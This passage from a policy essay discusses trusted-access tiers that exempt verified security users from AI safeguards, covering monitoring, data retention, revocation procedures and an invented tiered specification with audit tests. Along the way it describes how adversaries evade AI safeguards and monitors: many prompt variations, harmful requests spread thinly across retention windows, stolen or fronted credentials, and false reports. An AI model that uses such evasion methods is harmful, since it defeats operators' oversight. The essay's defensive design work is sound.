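Koi described the strategy as "build trust, accumulate users, then weaponize via a single update". The group may have planned this from the start or changed its mind later, but the badges would have helped it either way. If a thief could make 10 cents from each user's data, they would make $100 from 1,000 users and $20,000 from 200,000. The extension's good record attracted more users, which made betraying them more profitable. An operator that widens an exemption after years of good conduct creates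 a similar temptation.

Koi also argued that the attackers exploited how little the stores scrutinised an extension after approving it. Checking every update would have helped, but an extension that can download code every hour can change its behaviour without another update, so a store also has to monitor what the extension does on users' computers.

Similar cases followed in 2026. In July, Google and Microsoft withdrew ModHeader, a trusted extension with 1.6 million installs, after experts found that it could harvest data (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*). In September, the security company Socket identified 19 malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) describes that campaign. Outside researchers exposed all three operations, so an operator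 needs an easy way for outsiders to report a holder, and staff who act on the reports.

### Why access programmes keep users' data

An AI company can't look for patterns across requests it has already deleted. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is about 95%. Even if the successful prompt looked harmless on its own, it would look suspicious alongside the other 299.

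Larger operations can also spread their work across sessions and accounts. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions. Anthropic says that stolen business accounts are hard to detect without monitoring their traffic for abnormal behaviour.

For these reasons the Cyber Verification Program normally requires data retention. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt a customer from this.

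Many customers had previously used zero data retention, under which the AI company discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their objections to the new rule. Banks, law firms and drug companies have to follow strict rules about who may see inside information, privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A company that lets another supplier store such data may also have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Penetration testers have a further reason to object, because their requests can describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, and a thief who stole those records could use them to break in.

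Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read stored conversations, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. The access rules limit snooping, but they don't satisfy a law firm that can't let outsiders read its files at all.

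### Monitoring without access to the content

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a system to detect patterns without letting their own staff read customers' requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards about two weeks later. Data retention remains the default for Mythos and Fable 5.1, but eligible organisations can now use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead, which entered public beta in November. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pressure from business customers.

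Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works as follows:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials.
3. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations.

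OpenAI's system is similar, but it also sends OpenAI the type and severity of each alert, which the company can use to decide whether to restrict the customer. A customer can choose to share the relevant content to explain its work or appeal. OpenAI has also developed an option to keep the data on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

Both systems answer the main objection about confidentiality, but they leave more of the investigation to the customer. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has people for this, but a four-person security firm may leave alerts unread for weeks.

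Alerting the credential holder works better when the credential has been stolen than when an adversary controls the holder. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its API key, but if the holder is a front company, the alert warns the adversary. OpenAI's signal helps in that case because OpenAI learns that something is wrong even though it can't see the content. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going directly to customers, but under existing zero-retention agreements Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. An operator of a trust tier should insist on receiving at least that much, and should restore the normal safeguards if a holder ignores serious alerts.

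For severe risks, OpenAI can go further and withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. It can then keep and read content that its classifiers flag. This allows a proper investigation, but the notice gives a guilty customer time to stop.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds systems of this kind, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges for such systems. Updates are a challenge because customers have to trust that the new version still keeps the company's staff out.

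Short retention periods also limit monitoring. An adversary who spreads 20 harmful requests evenly over a year leaves at most two in any 30-day window. The operator could delete the content after 30 days but keep the classifier's scores for a year. The scores reveal much less about a client's secrets than the content does, and 20 moderately suspicious scores over a year could justify a closer look.

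### Withdrawing an exemption

An operator that can withdraw access at its own discretion, as Anthropic can, needs a procedure for doing so, agreed before the first emergency:

1. Set the triggers in advance. They could include one flag for severe harm, several weaker signals together, work outside the approved purpose, an unreported change of ownership, missing logs and a credible outside report.
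2. Narrow the exemption immediately. The operator restores the standard safeguards, ends open sessions and revokes API keys, but lets the holder continue ordinary work.
3. Investigate the cause. Theft, capture, a runaway agent and unusual but honest work can all produce the same alert. The operator should call the holder on a known number.
4. Notify the holder, normally on the same day. The notice states what has changed, which rule the activity may have broken, the dates involved and how to reply.
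5. Offer an appeal to someone who took no part in the decision, with a deadline for the answer.
6. Re-examine past activity, starting from when the problem may have begun.

The second step, narrowing the exemption, needs very little evidence because the harm to an honest user is small and temporary. Suppose an honest tester sends 100 requests a day and the standard safeguards wrongly block 12 of them. Narrowing the exemption during a three-day investigation would cause 36 wrongful blocks. Under the values in the earlier break-even example, a malicious holder who sends one harmful request a day would do 2,700 units of extra harm over those three days if the exemption were not narrowed. Narrowing is worthwhile if the chance that the holder is malicious exceeds about 1.3%.

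The operator doesn't need to permanently remove everyone with a 2% chance of being malicious, though the same calculation would seem to justify it. Doing so would remove 49 honest holders for every malicious one, and the standard safeguards already limit the harm while the operator gathers better evidence. EU regulators can likewise suspend a trusted flagger while they investigate.

Separate accounts and API keys let the operator restrict only the ones that caused the alert. When three accounts in a group of 75 look stolen, the other 72 can keep working. If evidence suggests that the organisation itself is a front, the operator has to restrict all 75.

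The notice should give enough detail for an honest holder to respond. "You broke our policy" is useless to a tester who sent 4,000 requests that month. But if the operator quotes the classifier's score or the words that triggered it, an adversary will learn what to avoid. The operator can instead give the type of activity and the time of the request, so the holder can find the request in its own records. The operator might briefly delay the notice if early warning would put a victim in danger.

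Appeals are harder when the operator can't read the evidence. A law firm may be innocent but forbidden to share the document that would prove it. An independent reviewer with the right legal clearance could read the document and report only whether the work was legitimate. Customers who hold their own logs may be able to delete them, so the operator should record when each log arrived and treat an unexplained gap as a reason to keep the exemption suspended.

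The operator should re-examine more than the flagged requests. If it learns in June that a new owner took control of a firm in March, it needs to review all the firm's activity since March. With 30-day retention, about two-thirds of the content will be gone, although older scores and flagged conversations may survive. The operator should also search other holders' requests for the same method and review anyone whom the removed holder vouched for. If the holder obtained exploit code for a particular product, warning the product's maker may still prevent an attack.

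### Wrongful withdrawal

If nearly all exemption holders are honest, even an accurate monitoring system will mostly flag honest ones. Suppose five of 2,000 holders are malicious, and the system flags 90% of malicious holders and 1% of honest ones. It flags about 20 honest holders and four or five malicious ones, so about four in five of the people investigated have done nothing wrong.

For a security firm, losing access during an attack could be much worse than 36 wrongful blocks. An attacker might deliberately trigger the loss of access by stealing one of the firm's keys and sending obviously malicious requests, or by filing false reports about the firm. The operator can reduce the damage by keeping low-risk help available, giving priority to reviews of holders in an active emergency, and restoring access automatically if it hasn't found anything by a set deadline. Automatic restoration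 would be unwise for the most dangerous biology work, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

Honest holders also suffer from the operator's own mistakes. After the fault in its Daybreak checks, OpenAI asked the affected holders to apply again. Putting those holders first in the queue and telling them which evidence needs rechecking would be fairer. The operator should also correct its records after a successful appeal, or the old alert may count against the holder next time.

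### Holders too important to remove

An exemption is hardest to withdraw when many other people rely on its holder. A security company that protects thousands of hospitals could be as hard for an AI company to remove as Symantec was for browser makers. Cutting it off at once may leave the hospitals without protection, but doing nothing may let an adversary keep using the exemption. The holder may also be one of the AI company's largest customers.

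Delay also does harm, as it did in Meta's cross-check program. While the operator still trusts the holder, it should therefore decide who can order a withdrawal, which functions the hospitals can't do without, and how another provider would take over those functions. The person who gives the order shouldn't have sales targets. The holder should put the essential functions in their own projects so that the operator can switch off exploit writing and keep malware analysis running.

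How quickly the operator withdraws access should depend on the danger. If a large holder is careless but not malicious, the operator can refuse new users and phase out existing access, much as Chrome did with Entrust. If an adversary controls the holder, a long transition gives the adversary more time. The operator can instead have its own staff do the essential work and send the hospitals the results, without giving the compromised company direct access. That would be expensive, so the operator should test it in an exercise before relying on it.

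## Design principles and a worked specification

An operator can practice withdrawing an exemption before it needs to, and an auditor can test the other parts of the exemption in much the same way. Eight principles cover the main design decisions. Each has a drawback and a test that could show the operator isn't following it.

1. Exempt holders from the smallest possible action. Different teams at Meta granted technical corrections that together let some accounts escape many kinds of enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests, so GPT-5.6 Sol's own training has to stop requests such as penetration tests of live systems. A narrower exemption would keep the screening for everything except defensive work. The cost is that honest users still meet some blocks. An auditor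 can list every check the credential switches off and use the classifier's silent scores to count the legitimate requests each check would have blocked last month. If a check would have blocked almost none, holders don't need an exemption from it.

2. Keep some prohibitions for everyone. Neymar's video stayed up for over a day because cross-check delayed the removal of even severe violations. The cost falls on defenders who imitate real attackers and lose techniques they have good reason to use. The auditor sends the same forbidden requests from an account in each tier, some plainly worded and some disguised. The block rates should be about the same.

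3. Match the exemption to the fact attested. X gave greater reach to anyone who paid for a tick. Asking for the right proof makes applications longer and records more complicated. The auditor picks 50 holders at random and traces each of their permissions to a dated piece of evidence. A permission that rests only on a "verified" label fails.

4. Bind the credential to each use. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes an attack that February by someone with little skill and several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second sign-in factor. Stronger binding locks out honest holders who lose their keys, and makes unattended programs harder to set up. The auditor copies a session token to another computer and tries to use it, then tries to reach a model the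 account isn't approved for.

5. Keep classifying and logging exempt requests. Clean Master spied on its users for about a year and a half after browser stores had approved it. The cost is a store of sensitive records that a thief might steal. The auditor plants harmful requests among a holder's normal ones and times how long reviewers take to open them. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI developers, also recommends testing misuse detection periodically with simulated attacks.

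6. Make grants expire. WoSign bought StartCom without telling browser makers, and a permanent grant would survive a hidden sale like that one. Renewal takes time, however. If 2,000 holders each spend two hours on it every year, they lose 4,000 hours. The auditor searches for active grants whose evidence is older than the rules allow, then tries to use one that expired the day before.

7. Separate admission from sales and politics. Meta's enforcement staff checked whether colleagues responsible for advertising growth would object before they closed accounts that broke the rules. Separation may cost the company some sales, and admissions staff can't draw on what the sales team knows about an applicant. OpenAI tells customers that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee Daybreak access. To test a rule like this, the auditor removes names, spending and political connections from 100 old applications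 and asks new reviewers to decide them again. If large customers do noticeably worse the second time, their names or spending probably helped them the first time.

8. Publish criteria, counts and error rates. Secrecy helped hide how far Meta's business interests had shaped cross-check. The cost is that adversaries can tailor their applications to published criteria. The auditor gives outsiders the criteria and 20 anonymised applications, and asks them to predict the decisions. If they often guess wrong, the operator is probably using criteria it hasn't published, or applying the published ones inconsistently.

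### Where recent guidance agrees and differs

Recent proposals would require stronger evidence for riskier access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts specialised biology models into four risk levels. Anyone may download a model at the lowest level. At the second, users need a link to a relevant institution or group, which an institutional email address can help show. At the third, they must also pass a stricter identity check, belong to the scientific community and give a reason for wanting the model. At the fourth, they also need a specific project, which the provider verifies.

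If the provider hosts the model instead of letting people download it, the requirements drop by one level. A hosted model is safer because the provider can monitor its use and keep its safeguards in place.

The proposals differ on how flexible the rules for evidence should be. Anthropic prefers proof that it can look up in a public registry. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemics, wants clear, objective criteria set in advance for its biological AI system. Carter and Butchello would sometimes let a reviewer accept a "reasonable explanation", because the usual tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones. Flexible judgement is fairer to small laboratories, but impostors can exploit it and auditors will find it harder to check. An operator can combine these approaches by publishing several accepted kinds of proof and letting reviewers accept other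 kinds if they record why.

The larger disagreement is about who should set the access tiers. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly set their own. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that national AI safety institutes and an international standards body define the tiers, the evidence and the conditions of access. In an essay for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees also argue that developers shouldn't decide alone, because private decisions can leave important industries unprotected and give some companies a competitive advantage. They would give priority to organisations, probably including Comcast, whose disruption would harm the public.

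Giving governments a larger role wouldn't necessarily make decisions more open. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new US process for advanced AI remained confidential. An operator can publish its criteria and let an outside auditor check its decisions without waiting for a regulator.

### An invented security model with two approved tiers

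Suppose a company offers an AI model for security work. The company expects to approve 2,000 defenders and 200 testers, who each send about 50 requests per working day.

| | Default | Defender | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Reviewing and patching code, sorting alerts | Also analysing malware and confirming flaws in a sealed test system | Also writing exploits and testing live systems whose owners have agreed |
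| Evidence | None | Identity check, and an employer's confirmation or public record of security work | Identity check with a live interview, proof of past testing, and the owner's consent for each target |
| Sign-in | Any standard method | Passkey. Programs use credentials that last one hour | Physical security key and registered device. Programs use one-hour credentials from an approved network address |
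| Human review | Serious flags | Serious flags and a random 0.5% of requests | All flags and a random 5% of requests |
| Expiry | None | 12 months | Six months. Consent for a target lasts up to 30 days |
| Appeal | A second classifier immediately, then a person within five days | A new reviewer within two days | A new reviewer within one day, or four hours during an attack |

Ransomware, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks stay blocked in every tier. When someone in the default tier asks for an exploit, the system passes the request to a less capable model. OpenAI similarly sent suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2.

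Defenders often need to know whether a patch works, but they don't need to keep the exploit. The model therefore runs the exploit itself against a sealed copy of the software and reports the result. This makes a stolen Defender account much less useful to a criminal.

The Tester tier is open to individuals, unlike the equivalent tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. That helps skilled independent researchers, but they have no employer to notice if they misuse their access. The company compensates by tying live tests to named targets and reviewing more requests. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to confirm that they carry out background checks, but that confirmation would mean little from a tester who works alone, so the live interview partly replaces it.

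The company can copy another of Anthropic's rules without much risk. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. A tester facing a two-week wait could then start analysing malware straight away.

In a month of 20 working days, defenders would send two million requests and testers 200,000. The random samples would total 10,000 requests from each tier. At one minute per request, each sample would occupy about one full-time reviewer, and the flagged requests would require additional reviewers. The admissions team reports to the head of safety, and sales staff can't see or reorder its queue.

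### Tests before launch

NIST's draft advises developers to establish that safeguards work before relying on them, but developers don't always publish evidence of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for proof that its containment measures, which included access controls, would be sufficient. The controls may work well, but the developer's framework gave outsiders little reason to think so.

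The invented company has to pass four tests before it opens the Tester tier.

| Test | Pass mark | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious applications | Rejects all 60 false applications and accepts at least 54 of 60 genuine ones | Change the accepted evidence and repeat the test |
| Stolen-credential drill | Blocks all 20 uses of copied credentials, and suspends a misused session within an hour in nine of ten drills | Fix the binding, or add reviewers and better alerts |
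| Timed revocation | Ends all exempt access within 60 seconds in ten of ten trials | Keep the tier off any product that missed the mark |
| Error rates between tiers | Blocks at most 3% of legitimate tester work, and releases at most 1% of the prohibited requests that the default tier blocks | Retrain the classifier or redraw the exemption |

The company's leaders consent in writing to the fictitious applications but don't tell the reviewers about them. Some applications come from invented firms, while others use a real firm's name with its permission or include altered certificates. Using forged passports could be illegal, so the auditor arranges test documents with the identity-checking supplier. NIST's draft recommends giving testers at least as much information as an attacker would have and considering whether to protect them from legal action.

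Even if the company rejects all 60 false applications, the true success rate for impostors could be as high as about 5%. If 100 impostors applied in a year, up to about five might get in on average. The genuine applications should include small and foreign firms, because a company could otherwise pass the test by rejecting everyone except well-known firms.

In the stolen-credential drill, volunteers give the auditor their passwords, session tokens and program credentials, which the auditor tries from another computer and network. The auditor then uses a volunteer's unlocked computer to send harmful requests, and the system discards the answers. Binding can't stop these requests, because the device and session are genuine, so this part tests the monitoring.

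Revocation time runs from the order to withdraw an exemption until every session, program and running agent is back under the default safeguards. At least one trial should take place on a Sunday night, to check that someone with authority to give the order is available.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells administrators to allow about 10 minutes for workspace changes to take effect and up to about 15 for API changes. Those times are for routine changes, and OpenAI may be able to cut off a dangerous account faster. But a program that sends one request per second could send 900 in 15 minutes.

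To meet the 60-second limit, the hypothetical system looks up the holder's status for every request. If the lookup fails, the default safeguards apply, whereas browsers often accept a certificate when they can't check its status. The drawback is that a fault in the lookup service would take away every tester's exemption at once.

To compare error rates, the auditor sends 1,000 legitimate testing tasks and 1,000 prohibited requests through each tier. Suppose the default tier blocks 600 of the legitimate tasks and 950 of the prohibited requests. The Tester tier passes if it blocks no more than 30 of the legitimate tasks and releases no more than 9 of those 950 prohibited requests. If it blocked 300 legitimate tasks, testers would lose much of the benefit, but thieves would still have a reason to steal their accounts. If it released 50 of the prohibited requests, the exemption would be wider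 than the company intended.

A model may respond differently to the same request, so the auditor should run the default tier twice and see how much the results vary before attributing a small difference to the exemption. The company should also repeat the comparison for each new model, since it may refuse different things.

### Whether to publish the holders' names

Publishing the names of approved testers would help outsiders spot favouritism and false claims of approval. It would also give attackers a list of people whose accounts are worth stealing. Good binding reduces this danger, but an attacker could still bribe or threaten the testers.

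Keeping the list private offers only partial protection, because some companies advertise their approval. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* announced the security company's approval and included what it called the first public map of how the industry uses the programme. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported another firm's approval. An attacker can therefore assemble a partial list from press releases. A full official list would also reveal the firms and individuals who had chosen to stay quiet, who may have the least protection.

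The public also gains less from knowing these names than from knowing the names of trusted flaggers, because a tester's exemption gives no power over other people's posts.

For this system, the company should keep the names private by default and publish almost everything else:

- the criteria and accepted evidence for each tier
- the numbers of applications, approvals, rejections and withdrawals, by country and size of organisation
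- the share of approvals that went to existing customers
- waiting times, error rates and the results of appeals.

A count can identify a firm if it is the only one approved in a small country, so the company should combine any group of fewer than ten members with another group. It should publish how often the classifier misses harmful requests, but not the wordings that got past it. This follows NIST's draft, which recommends sharing as much detail about safeguards as possible without making them ineffective.

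An organisation can choose to appear on a public list, but the list should never name its individual users. A client who wants to check that a tester is approved can ask the tester for a single-use code and enter it on the company's website. The site then confirms the approval without revealing anyone else's.

Keeping the names private could still hide favouritism, so an outside auditor sees the full list, including each holder's spending and any ties to the company or a government. The auditor publishes its conclusions without the names. The company shouldn't be able to edit those conclusions or dismiss the auditor for reaching them, since the public has no other way to check who was admitted.
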